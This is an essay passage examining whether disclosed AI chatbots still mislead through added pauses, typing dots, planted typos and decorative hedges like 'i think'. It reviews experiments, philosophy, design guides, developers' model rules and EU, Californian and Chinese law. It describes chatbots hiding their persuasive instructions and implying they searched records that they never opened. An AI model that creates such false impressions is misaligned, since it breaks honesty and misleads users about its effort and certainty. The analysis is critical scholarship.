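A 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues gave companies a financial reason not to disclose that a sales caller is a chatbot. In the experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

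Temple University's Fox School, where Luo worked, titled its summary of the research *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*. *Machines vs. Humans* also found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss. But a late disclosure leaves customers thinking they are talking to a person while they listen to the offer.

The customers who heard the early disclosure were curt and bought less because they thought the chatbot knew less and had less empathy. A corrected typo or a thoughtful pause can improve these impressions, so a company that must disclose that its chatbot is an AI has a motive to add them. The experiment doesn't show that any company has done so for this reason.

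*Selling in the Wild* (2026) still calls this the best-known field experiment, but the chatbots in it followed highly structured scripts, and the customers had much less experience of AI than people have now. Disclosure could make a large difference in 2019 because many of those customers hadn't realised they were talking to a chatbot.

The statement "I am an AI" tells people much less if they already know they are talking to one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with the same chatbot, which argued for the policy. Some participants saw no label. Others saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. The rest saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal that it was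 trying to persuade them.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. That figure may slightly overstate recall, since 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported seeing one. Inattention still doesn't explain the result, because in every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

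The label didn't make the chatbot seem colder either. Any effect on warmth was smaller than 5.2 points out of 100, even with the banner on screen throughout. If the chatbot had seemed warm only because people lost track of what it was, a constant reminder should have made it seem colder. This is weak evidence against the habit account, since the experiment didn't vary any humanlike cues.

The instructions gave people new information. Participants who read them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, and the chatbot changed their opinions only about half as much. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they didn't simply leave early. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their design can't separate the effects of the purpose, the method and the instruction to conceal it.

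Research on plain labels for written messages has found something similar. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) report in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels can make people think content is less accurate, while having limited effects beyond that.

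A label that discloses a commercial purpose can also fail. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants in which AI shopping assistants steered people towards sponsored products. In one condition, the assistant tried to persuade people while explicit labels, modelled on those in online shops, disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers later told participants that the experiment was about manipulation by AI. The sales rate then fell by 5 percentage points in the labelled condition, almost the same as in conditions without labels. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, the explanation should have reduced sales less in the labelled condition.

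Participants in the policy experiment were shown long quotations from the instructions, while those in the shopping experiment saw brief, familiar labels, which may be why only the first disclosure worked. People also have years of practice ignoring sponsored labels. So a company can't assume that any extra disclosure will work. It has to tell people something they didn't know, in a form they will take in.

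### Repeating the reminder

Some policies require chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that the reminders help people who seek out a chatbot for company. Such people know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway.

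Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might even deepen users' attachment to it. Campos-Castillo says that users who know this confide in it more readily, since it won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer. Similarly, *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that confiding more deeply in AI was associated with seeing it as non-human and with feeling that it followed one's way of thinking. The result is exploratory, and it doesn't rule out that people who confide a lot come to see the AI as more like themselves.

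Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that an isolated user could feel more alone when told again that their only source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, they fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less risk in less emotional conversations and call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. They argue from earlier studies, so their argument doesn't establish how often reminders do harm.

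Repeating "I'm an AI" before every message in the shop's chat would probably be harmless but useless, because the customer who thinks the assistant spent eight seconds searching already knows it is an AI.

### "I am an AI, and this pause is added"

A customer who reads "I'm an AI, and this pause is added" learns what caused the wait, and knowing the cause can discredit a natural sign. The table compares the two statements on the five target beliefs.

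| Belief | "I'm an AI" | "I'm an AI, and this pause is added" |
|---|---|---|
| A person is there | Contradicts it | Contradicts it |
| Someone is typing | Discredits it, if the reader thinks it through | Also removes the wait as evidence of typing |
| The answer took effort | Doesn't correct it, and may support it | Removes the wait as evidence of effort |
| The speaker is in doubt | Doesn't correct it | Doesn't correct it |
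| There is a mind that cares | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The customer still can't tell from the longer statement whether the assistant checked the order. They might reasonably assume it did, since the date must have a source. If the assistant never opened the record, the shop would have to say so or, better, have it open the record. If the assistant spent three of the eight seconds searching, "part of this pause is added" would be more accurate.

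Explaining the pause doesn't correct the impression the hedge gives either. That would take a separate statement, such as "I write 'i think' whether or not I'm sure". Removing the decorative hedge is simpler and keeps the phrase usable as a warning of uncertainty.

None of these experiments tested a statement that a pause was artificial. The policy experiment comes closest, and it gives some reason to expect that the longer statement would work better than "I'm an AI" alone. But its participants learned the purpose of the chatbot's behaviour, so a comparable statement from the shop would have to give a reason, such as "we add this pause because customers trust slower answers more". Customers would also have to believe the shop. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a company can misstate its purpose, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

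The longer statement might not spoil the effect of the pause. Gendler observes that people can cultivate an alief under "conditions of full disclosure", whereas those who trick themselves into a belief have to hide the trick from themselves. Someone who sets a watch five minutes fast knows that it is wrong and still hurries when they see it. If customers who know about the timer still prefer the slower answers, the pause may be affecting them in the same way, or it may just give them time to read.

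## Defences: shared pretence, convention and benefit

A company can admit that the disclosure "I'm an AI" doesn't explain the AI's pauses and typos, and still defend them. It can argue that customers knowingly play along with a character, that pauses and typos no longer mean what they used to, or that customers are better off with them.

### Playing along with a character

People often talk to robots as if they were alive while knowing that they are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by comparing robots to statues, puppets and stage characters. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think of it as a block of marble, a statue, or a young man about to fight Goliath, and can switch between these without getting confused. They argue that people can likewise think of a robot as a machine, a depiction, or the character it depicts.

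One of their examples is an encounter between three Danes and a serving robot that had no arms. When the robot's voice said "Cheers!", one woman lifted her glass and replied. A moment later she chatted to her companions in Danish in front of the robot, which had spoken only English. This would have been rude if the robot had been a person. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo also held both views. They wrote online that Aibo got angry or was part of the family, yet 75% of their posts contained words such as "battery" or "computer".

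Mallory (2023) applies a similar idea to text in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, arguing that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning and that users make believe it does, as children make believe that a doll is a baby. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed that ELIZA was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

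Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes the same pattern in current users, who can be deeply attached to a chatbot and still feel no moral hesitation about wiping its memory.

If these accounts are right, the shop's customer can enjoy the "hmm" and the clumsy typing without believing that anything hesitated or typed. Coeckelbergh's *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2018) compares such illusions to magic shows, in which the audience takes part in the performance. *Who's there depicting identity in interaction*, a commentary on Clark and Fischer's paper, argues that all social interaction involves depicting social roles, which would include human staff serving customers.

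### Which features belong to the story

People who join in a pretence need to know what to imagine and what to take as fact. Clark and Fischer point out that only some features of a depiction depict anything. Viewers of the *David* learn about the young man from the statue's shape, but not from damage to the marble.

Timing is harder to sort this way. Clark and Fischer note that when a robot stops moving, people have to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. A theatre audience can face a similar problem when an actor pauses, because Hamlet may be thinking or the actor may have forgotten the line. In the shop's chat, nothing on the screen shows whether the eight seconds belong to the character or to the computer. Carroll (2023) observes in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* that robots can blur the line between character and prop in ways that delight or confuse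 people.

Playing along with a character doesn't make everything about it imaginary. When someone kicks a ball back and forth with Honda's robot Asimo, the character is fictional, but Clark and Fischer point out that the ball and the kicking are real. Similarly, the shop's assistant may be a fictional character, but the order is real, and the customer will assume the search is too.

Mallory's explanation of how people learn facts from chatbots clarifies this problem. A speaker who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot in order to tell them where the town is. If Crotone were on the heel, the remark would mislead them, even though nobody thinks Italy is really a boot. Similarly, "i think it ships friday" misleads a customer if the date is firm, because the customer wants to know the real date and how far to rely on it.

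Mallory argues that either people make believe that chatbots are agents or humanity faces mass delusion. But a customer who wrongly thinks a program searched the order records has made an ordinary mistake about what the software did, which is neither make-believe nor mass delusion. Performing a role doesn't excuse causing such a mistake. A human shop assistant who stands behind the stockroom door for a minute without looking for the shoes, then comes back and says there are no more in size nine, has deceived the customer.

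Not everyone plays along with the pretence, either. Clark and Fischer describe studies in which between 40% and 97% of people returned a robot's greeting. About half the visitors to a robot receptionist at a university began with a greeting, while the rest went straight to their questions, as if using an information kiosk. A customer who wants to use an AI that way can ignore the "hmm" but still has to wait through the eight-second delay.

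*The now and future of social robots as depictions* (Malle and Zhao, 2023) separates the philosophical claim that robots *are* depictions from the psychological claim that people *think of them* as depictions. The shop needs the psychological claim to be true of its own customers. In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher wants developers to make clear to users that an AI agent is a fictional individual. That would help with the assistant's apparent personality, but the shop would also have to say that the pauses are part of the fiction.

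The pretence defence therefore works fairly well for the beliefs that someone is typing and that a mind cares, but not for beliefs about effort and doubt, because customers use those to decide what to do in the real world.

### When a cue loses its old meaning

Phones play the click of a mechanical shutter when they take a photo, although few people who hear it think about a shutter. People now take the sound to mean that the phone has taken the picture, which is true. The folder and trashcan icons on a computer desktop hardly mislead anyone, because people have learned what the computer does with a file they drag onto them. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* nevertheless calls these icons "perhaps the most familiar deception of all".

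A company can argue that typing dots have changed in the same way and now mean only "wait, a reply is coming". That message is true even if a timer is holding back a finished reply. Lowercase has arguably changed more, since many readers take it only as a casual tone. The argument is weaker for a typo, which most people still read as a slip, and it fails for "i think", which people still use to express doubt.

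The shop could test the argument by replacing the dots with the words "a reply is coming". If customers then rated the answers as less thoughtful, the dots were probably conveying more than that. In the experiment with waits of up to 20 seconds, some regular AI users took the delay itself as a sign that the AI was thinking, so even regular users have not all settled on the meaning "wait".

A convention also protects only the people who know it. Children play with pretend characters from an early age, but according to research that Clark and Fischer cite, they don't tell fictional worlds apart as adults do until they are seven or older. Clark and Fischer say it is an open question what children understand about social robots at each age.

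Adults can miss a convention too. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) point out in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that some people with dementia come to believe a toy doll is a real baby, and try to feed it or give up their own bed for it. Sharkey and Sharkey also cite evidence that lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in things. Someone in distress who writes to a chatbot might take a long row of dots as a sign that it is choosing its words carefully, even if most users see only a loading sign.

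Pacific Standard reports that no bus serves the bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf. Patients with dementia who wander off see the sign and wait there until someone gently invites them back inside. The staff know the sign is fake, but it works because the patients read it in the ordinary way. A company that defends its typing dots as a convention has to ask whether its customers know the dots are imitation, as the staff know about the sign, or take them at face value, as the patients do.

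### Benevolent deception

The bus stop deceives the patients and probably keeps them safe. Could an artificial pause be justified in the same way? In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define "benevolent deception" as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They argue that because deception is stigmatised, researchers have concentrated on malicious cases and ignored beneficial ones.

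Adar became interested in the subject as a student, after learning about the electronic telephone switches of the 1960s. The switches sometimes misdialled, and engineers had them connect the call to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was theirs, hung up and dialled again. Pacific Standard also describes research on rehabilitation robots that report less force than a patient is exerting, to help the patient get past a sense of weakness.

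The tax program TurboTax shows a preset progress bar that makes it appear to be processing the user's figures. The delay is meant to build customers' confidence in the product, according to the University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017). The Prindle Institute (2016) reports a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed dummy thermostats, which cut service calls by more than 75%.

| Deception | False impression | Possible gain for the user | Possible gain for the provider |
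|---|---|---|---|
| Misdialled call | The caller made the mistake | No confusing error message | A reputation for reliability |
| Progress bar | The program is still calculating | Reassurance | Confidence in its product |
| Dummy thermostat | The dial changes the temperature | A sense of control | Fewer service calls |
| Rehabilitation robot | The patient is pushing less hard | Faster recovery | A more effective product |

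All four can benefit both sides, so the definition by Adar and colleagues doesn't distinguish between them. Pacific Standard reports that Adar tried to distinguish deception that benefits the user from deception that benefits a system's owner but harms the user. The thermostat is hard to classify because an office worker may enjoy turning the dial but stay cold, and has stopped phoning the people who could fix the heating. Shim and Arkin (2016), who tested deceptive robots with elderly people, set a stricter standard with "other-oriented" deception, which benefits the person deceived.

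The kind of benefit the false belief produces also matters. A placebo can really reduce a patient's pain. A progress bar in tax software can really reassure a customer, but it doesn't make the tax return more accurate. An added pause can likewise make an answer seem more thoughtful without improving it. The timer adds this pause whether the answer is right or wrong. The resulting confidence helps if the answer is right and the customer needed confidence to act on it, but does harm if the answer is wrong.

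Some of the benefits don't need deception. For example, a pause that gives people time to read works just as well if they know about it. A company that wants to keep the pause secret should be able to explain what customers gain from not knowing.

### Who gains from a humanlike chatbot?

In *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) tested humanlike cues on customers of an American retailer that buys used women's clothing. The retailer's chatbot on Facebook Messenger asked customers what they wanted to sell, offered a price and, if they accepted, took their details and produced a shipping label. The experiment ran in November and December 2018 with 323 customers.

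The researchers switched three sets of features on or off at random:

- **Social presence:** a human first name, casual language, typing dots and read receipts.
- **Delay:** a wait that matched a typing speed of 70 words a minute.
- **Humour:** a joke just before the price.

| Number of features | Estimated share of customers who completed the process |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One | 9.3% |
| Two | 7.6% |
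| Three | 13.4% |

The chatbot with all three features did reliably better than the plain one, but the estimates are rough because only about 27 people completed the process. Of the individual features, the joke raised completion by 6.7 percentage points, while the delay and social presence had no measurable effect. The researchers later tested social presence alone on 546 customers and found a gain of about 5 points. In a separate online test, paid participants liked the delayed chatbot less than the plain one, perhaps because waiting lowered their hourly pay.

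So the delay alone did little for the retailer. Even the joke's effect is hard to interpret, because customers who didn't get a joke had to wait instead. The chatbot asked them for a moment to total up the estimate, then paused for five seconds, though it almost certainly didn't need that long to multiply the price per item by the number of items. The joke may have helped partly because the alternative was so dull.

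A bigger problem in applying the experiment to disclosed AI is that the researchers removed the disclosure when they added the dots and casual language. The plain version introduced itself as "an automated service bot", while the social presence version opened with a line such as "Hi I'm Teddy". The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Schanke and colleagues tried to settle this with a follow-up test on 52 people. Participants found the fully humanlike chatbot somewhat more likeable when it was named "Customer Service Chatbot" than when it had a human name. The researchers suggest that people soon realised they were talking to a chatbot, and that the human name then looked like an attempt to deceive them. They conclude that the gain in completed deals doesn't depend on hiding the AI. But the test was small, the difference fell short of the usual standard for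 significance, and participants rated how pleasant the chat was but didn't sell any clothes.

The retailer completed more deals, but the benefit to customers is less clear. Those who wanted to sell and would otherwise have given up were probably better off, though the researchers didn't ask whether people were glad afterwards.

Schanke and colleagues randomly varied the price offered, around $3.50 an item. When the chatbot had all three humanlike features, an extra dollar per item raised the completion rate by about 15 percentage points, while with none the price made no reliable difference. They think a more humanlike chatbot puts people in a mood to negotiate or to judge whether an offer is fair. The price result counts against the fear that humanlike cues simply make customers compliant.

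Customers who saw all three features were also 13.6 percentage points more likely to give their legal name and phone number. The researchers suggest that humanlike cues make people more willing to share personal information, which may explain part of the increase in deals. However, the chatbot required these details to produce the label, so anyone who wanted to sell had to give them. The increase in sharing may therefore mostly reflect the increase in customers who decided to sell.

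More recent experiments offer little support for the benefit defence. Slowing down GPT-4o made its answers seem more thoughtful but did not reliably increase trust, and making a chatbot more humanlike did not reliably make it seem more competent.

### What the critics object to

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception can be wrong even when it is unintended. In their view, deception occurs when a machine's appearance or behaviour gives someone a false belief, and it is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They reject Sorell and Draper's narrower view that deception is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own ends. They also don't go as far as Robert Sparrow, who thinks an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is.

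They worry that people may neglect human relationships because a machine seems to care about them, or may trust it with decisions it isn't fit to make. The shop's typo seems unlikely to cause either harm. Wrongly believing that the assistant checked an order is a minor case of misplaced trust, but the same mistake about a medicine would be serious.

Sharkey and Sharkey hold that developers and sellers share the blame for harmful deception they should have foreseen. They would prohibit products for sensitive uses, such as robots that care for children or frail older people, unless the maker could show that the product improves well-being. By that standard, a company couldn't defend simulated hesitation in a children's companion by saying that nobody had proved it harmful.

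Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's 2019 paper is about what they call dishonest anthropomorphism, in which designers use people's ingrained responses to humanlike features against them. Their objection doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief, so it could apply to a corrected typo even if every customer knows a program produced it.

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale describes "banal deception", illusions so ordinary and useful that people hardly notice them. Users help maintain these illusions and benefit from them. On his account, people who play along can still be deceived. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that such deception is becoming harder to spot and easier to live with because it is built into default settings and automated suggestions.

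In *The Atlantic* in 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to forbid them because they threaten the trust that society depends on, much as counterfeit money does. A disclosed assistant isn't passing as human, so the charge doesn't apply to it directly. But the comparison with money suggests that a fake cue might harm people who never use the shop's chat.

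### Damage to signals between people

Someone who unknowingly receives a forged banknote and spends it may lose nothing. But everyone who uses the currency is harmed, because they now have to check each note. A typo that an AI plants could harm people in a similar way, whether or not it deceives the person who reads it.

Suppose someone receives 1,000 messages from people and 1,000 from programs, without labels. If 10% of the people's messages contain a typo and 1% of the programs' do, 100 of the 110 messages with typos come from people, or 91%. If programs start making typos as often as people do, that share falls to 50%, and a typo no longer helps the reader tell who is writing. The people who wrote those 100 messages lose some evidence that they wrote them themselves.

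Disclosure limits this damage. A reader who knows that a message comes from an AI can ignore its typos when judging what typos mean in messages from friends. The label can get lost, though, if a customer pastes the assistant's answer into a group chat. Tools that add typos to a person's AI-written emails do more damage, because they are meant to hide the fact that an AI wrote them.

Even when an AI is labelled, habits people form with it may carry over to their conversations with each other. Rini (2023) points out in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* that language models learned from human conversation and will in turn influence how humans talk. If people get used to ignoring "i think" from assistants that say it all the time, they may take less notice when a colleague says it and means it. That would be a greater loss than the typo, because people rely on each other's hedges when they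 make decisions. None of the experiments on these cues tests this prediction.

### Letting users switch the cues on

The Prindle Institute notes that deception in medicine, including the use of placebos, can violate a patient's autonomy and informed consent. In a chat, a setting could let customers give informed consent. For example, the shop could offer an option called "Simulated typing" that is off by default, and explain that it adds pauses, typing dots and a few typos to messages that are already finished.

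A customer who turns this setting on knows which features are part of the pretence without having to learn a convention, because the setting explains them. Pacific Standard compares helpful deception by software to a personal trainer who covers the treadmill's display to make the runner go faster. A runner who asked for this has little reason to complain.

The shop could also use the setting to test whether customers like the cues. People rarely change settings, so low use would prove little, but the shop could ask each new customer to choose. If most of them declined the pauses after reading the explanation, the shop could hardly still claim to add them for the customers' sake.

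Much depends on the wording and the default. Customers can't tell from an option called "More natural conversation" that a timer will hold back finished replies. If the option is on by default, most customers will never see an explanation, and that they could have turned it off doesn't show that they agreed to it. Narwane and colleagues are concerned about this kind of default.

Even a clear choice to turn on simulated hesitation may not last. Someone who turns it on in a companion app for fun may come to depend on the companion and, months later, mistake a long pause for reluctance. Friend and Goffin discuss critics' fears that emotionally responsive chatbots leave users open to dependency and exploitation in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*. A child using a parent's account also hasn't chosen the setting.

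A switch for casual tone is least useful for hedges, because customers who turn it on still need to know which dates are doubtful. The shop could make lowercase and jokes optional and use "i think" only for dates that might change.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A restaurant worker who answers a call from an AI booking agent can't adjust how often it says "um", because only the agent's user controls that setting, if there is one.

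## Design guides, developers' rules and law

A setting protects only the people who can change it, so a restaurant worker who answers an AI's call has to rely on rules written by others. Design guides for companies cover how a chatbot should talk, language model developers publish rules for their models' behavior, and lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots directly. Most of the new laws require an AI to identify itself. The shop's assistant already does that in its first line, which leaves open which rules apply to the pause, the typo and the "i think" that follow.

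### Natural and truthful

Google's *Learn about conversation*, part of a guide for developers, teaches Grice's cooperative principle and four maxims, and describes the maxim of Quality as concerning "the truth of what we say". Google has also written that it follows the principle when designing conversations for its Assistant, for example to avoid giving too much or too little information.

Some guides recommend both naturalness and honesty. In *Conversation design*, the business software company ServiceNow recommends the natural patterns of human conversation as a model for assistants. A few lines later it lists the rule "Be truthful: Don't say things you know aren't true", but doesn't say which takes priority. The speech software company Nuance treats honesty as part of the imitation. It recommends Grice's principles, which include giving correct information, as a way to "create more human-like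 interactions".

This advice is of little help to a designer considering a typing delay. The delay is natural, and it isn't a statement, so a rule against untrue statements doesn't cover it.

The hedge "i think", however, becomes more misleading when the assistant follows the maxims elsewhere. If its other messages are clear, relevant and brief, customers have more reason to take the hedge at face value.

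Pauses can have an honest use in conversation. In a document for developers of Assistant apps, Google explains that pace and silence help people tell when it is their turn to speak. The dots between the shop's three short messages could similarly show that another message is coming. That would justify a second or so between messages, but not eight seconds before the first.

Google Design advises companies to begin with a persona, "the ideal employee to represent your brand". An employee would pause to look up an order, so a designer using this persona may add the pause without asking whether the software looks anything up. Because bots can have a personality, Microsoft's 2018 guidelines for responsible bots advise designers to make clear to users that they aren't dealing with another person. This advice is about identity, and the shop has followed it.

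### Typing indicators in platform documentation

The messaging platform Telegram lets a bot display a status such as "typing" for up to five seconds at a time, and recommends that developers use it only when a reply will take a noticeable time to arrive. The advice applies to waits that already exist, when the user needs to know something is happening. A developer who follows the spirit of this advice would show the status during a search and send the reply as soon as it is ready.

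IBM's documentation for Watson Assistant describes a "pause" response. The developer sets its length in milliseconds and chooses whether the customer sees a typing indicator. IBM suggests using it to give a slow task time to finish, which is a real reason to wait. But the same settings would let a shop show the typing indicator for eight seconds when the answer is already finished.

### Anthropic's constitution

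*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to avoid lying to people or actively deceiving them. This includes white lies and false impressions that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framing. By ruling out white lies, Anthropic also rejects the defence that a small deception is fine if it makes the user feel better.

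A summary of the document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, lists its honesty requirements as being "truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative" and avoiding epistemic cowardice, which roughly means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. Calibration applies to the hedge in "i think it ships friday". If the order record gives Friday as a firm date, the hedge expresses less confidence than the evidence supports, whatever tone the shop wanted.

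The typo is harder to classify because it can create a false impression without asserting anything. Anthropic also lets companies that deploy Claude give it its own name and personality, and a shop could argue that clumsy typing is part of the character. But whatever the company's instructions, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their interests. A misspelled "check" from an assistant that has already introduced itself as an AI doesn't clearly break either rule.

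Claude writes the text, but the shop's software may control when it appears, and Claude may have no information about the delay. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so it places no duties on the shop. Companies that deploy Claude take on responsibility for using it appropriately when they accept Anthropic's usage policies.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document now follows five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

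That description fits the beliefs about effort and doubt unusually well. A model isn't truthful about what it does if it writes "I've checked your order" without opening the record, or about its uncertainty if it writes "i think" about a firm date. A pause could also mislead people about what the model does, but here too a developer can add it in separate software that gives the model no information about it.

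OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in the same revision, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Style is now meant to depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). This seems right for lowercase typing, which a customer may like or dislike without being misled.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI classified principles such as loving humanity as style when it removed them. A developer could make a similar mistake by treating a hedge such as "i think" as only a matter of tone.

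The developer's instructions also matter. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers direct their own applications within limits that OpenAI sets. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy largely unchanged in the October version and noted that the weakest rules, called guidelines, are defaults that context can override. A 2025 version of the Spec let developers give the model a persona and didn't count this as deception, because OpenAI's other rules were supposed to protect users from manipulation.

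A rule in the Spec doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick points out.

### The European duty to disclose

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. A transitional period for some older systems ended on December 2, but it covered only the machine-readable marking of generated content.

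The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 20, 2026) explain that the notice must convey the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. Under the guidelines, "I'm an AI" at the start of the chat would be enough. "Hi, I'm your assistant" would be too ambiguous, and a notice found only in the terms and conditions would not count. One prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

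The Commission explains that disclosure should help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on them too much and adjust their trust. A customer who believes the assistant spent eight seconds searching may trust its answer too much, which is the kind of mistake the law is meant to prevent. But Article 50(1) only requires the shop to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, so it can comply without mentioning the timer.

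Humanlike style can still affect whether a provider must disclose. A provider may leave out the notice if the interaction is obviously artificial, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It tells providers to consider writing patterns, among other factors, so a company that makes its chatbot misspell words would weaken its case for leaving out the notice.

The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it. If a typo such as "chekc" prompts a customer to write "wait are you a real person", the assistant must say that it is an AI. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, AI companions and complaints handling. A chat about a lost parcel might count as one of these settings, but the reminder would again cover only the assistant's identity.

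One passage in the guidelines could support a wider reading. In it, the Commission says it wants people properly informed, "avoiding any risks of deception or manipulation before and throughout the interaction". A regulator might quote this against a cue that makes people forget or doubt the disclosure. But the passage is about notices of artificial origin, so it would be hard to apply to a false impression that an AI had done a search.

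The duty falls on the provider, which isn't always the company that customers see. If the shop built its assistant, or had it built, and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider. If it bought a finished assistant, the vendor must build in the disclosure. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

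The Commission also says that an AI agent that contacts other people should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A restaurant worker who takes its call would then know whom it is booking for, which partly answers Danaher's question about whose purposes a robot serves. The worker still wouldn't know whether an "um" reflected any real processing.

### The European ban on manipulation

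The Commission points out that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful in other respects. The system may still fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, which have applied since February 2, 2025. One of them covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It isn't limited to deception about identity, so in principle it could cover false signs of effort or doubt from a disclosed AI.

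The conditions are strict, though. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The shop's chat is far from causing significant harm, since a customer who wrongly trusts the Friday date may just receive a parcel late. A medical chatbot would carry more legal risk if it displayed "Checking your prescriptions" without checking anything and persuaded a patient to combine two dangerous drugs. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the false display caused the patient's decision, and the patient might have trusted the advice without it.

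### California's two chatbot laws

A 2018 California law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a sale or a vote. As passed, the law protects a company that clearly discloses the bot, so the disclosure in the shop's first line would defeat a claim under it, even if every typo was deliberate.

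A second law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and took effect on January 1, 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it is AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a human.

Humanlike cues could help bring a product under this second law. Its definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by displaying humanlike features and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. A companion that hesitates and corrects its typing fits this definition better than one that answers like a search engine. But once the law applies, its disclosure rule is again about whether the user knows they are talking to an AI. Bots used only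 for customer service are exempt, so the law would not cover the shop's assistant.

### China's rules on humanlike interaction

China regulates the imitation of people more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* in April 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. They apply to services offered to the public that simulate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. They don't cover ordinary customer service unless it involves sustained emotional interaction.

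So these measures would apply to a companion app that uses "hmm", but not to the shop's assistant, which also uses it.

Companion services must tell users that they are interacting with AI, and they still face limits on what they do after disclosing this. Article 8 prohibits psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests, and pandering to users until they become emotionally dependent. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

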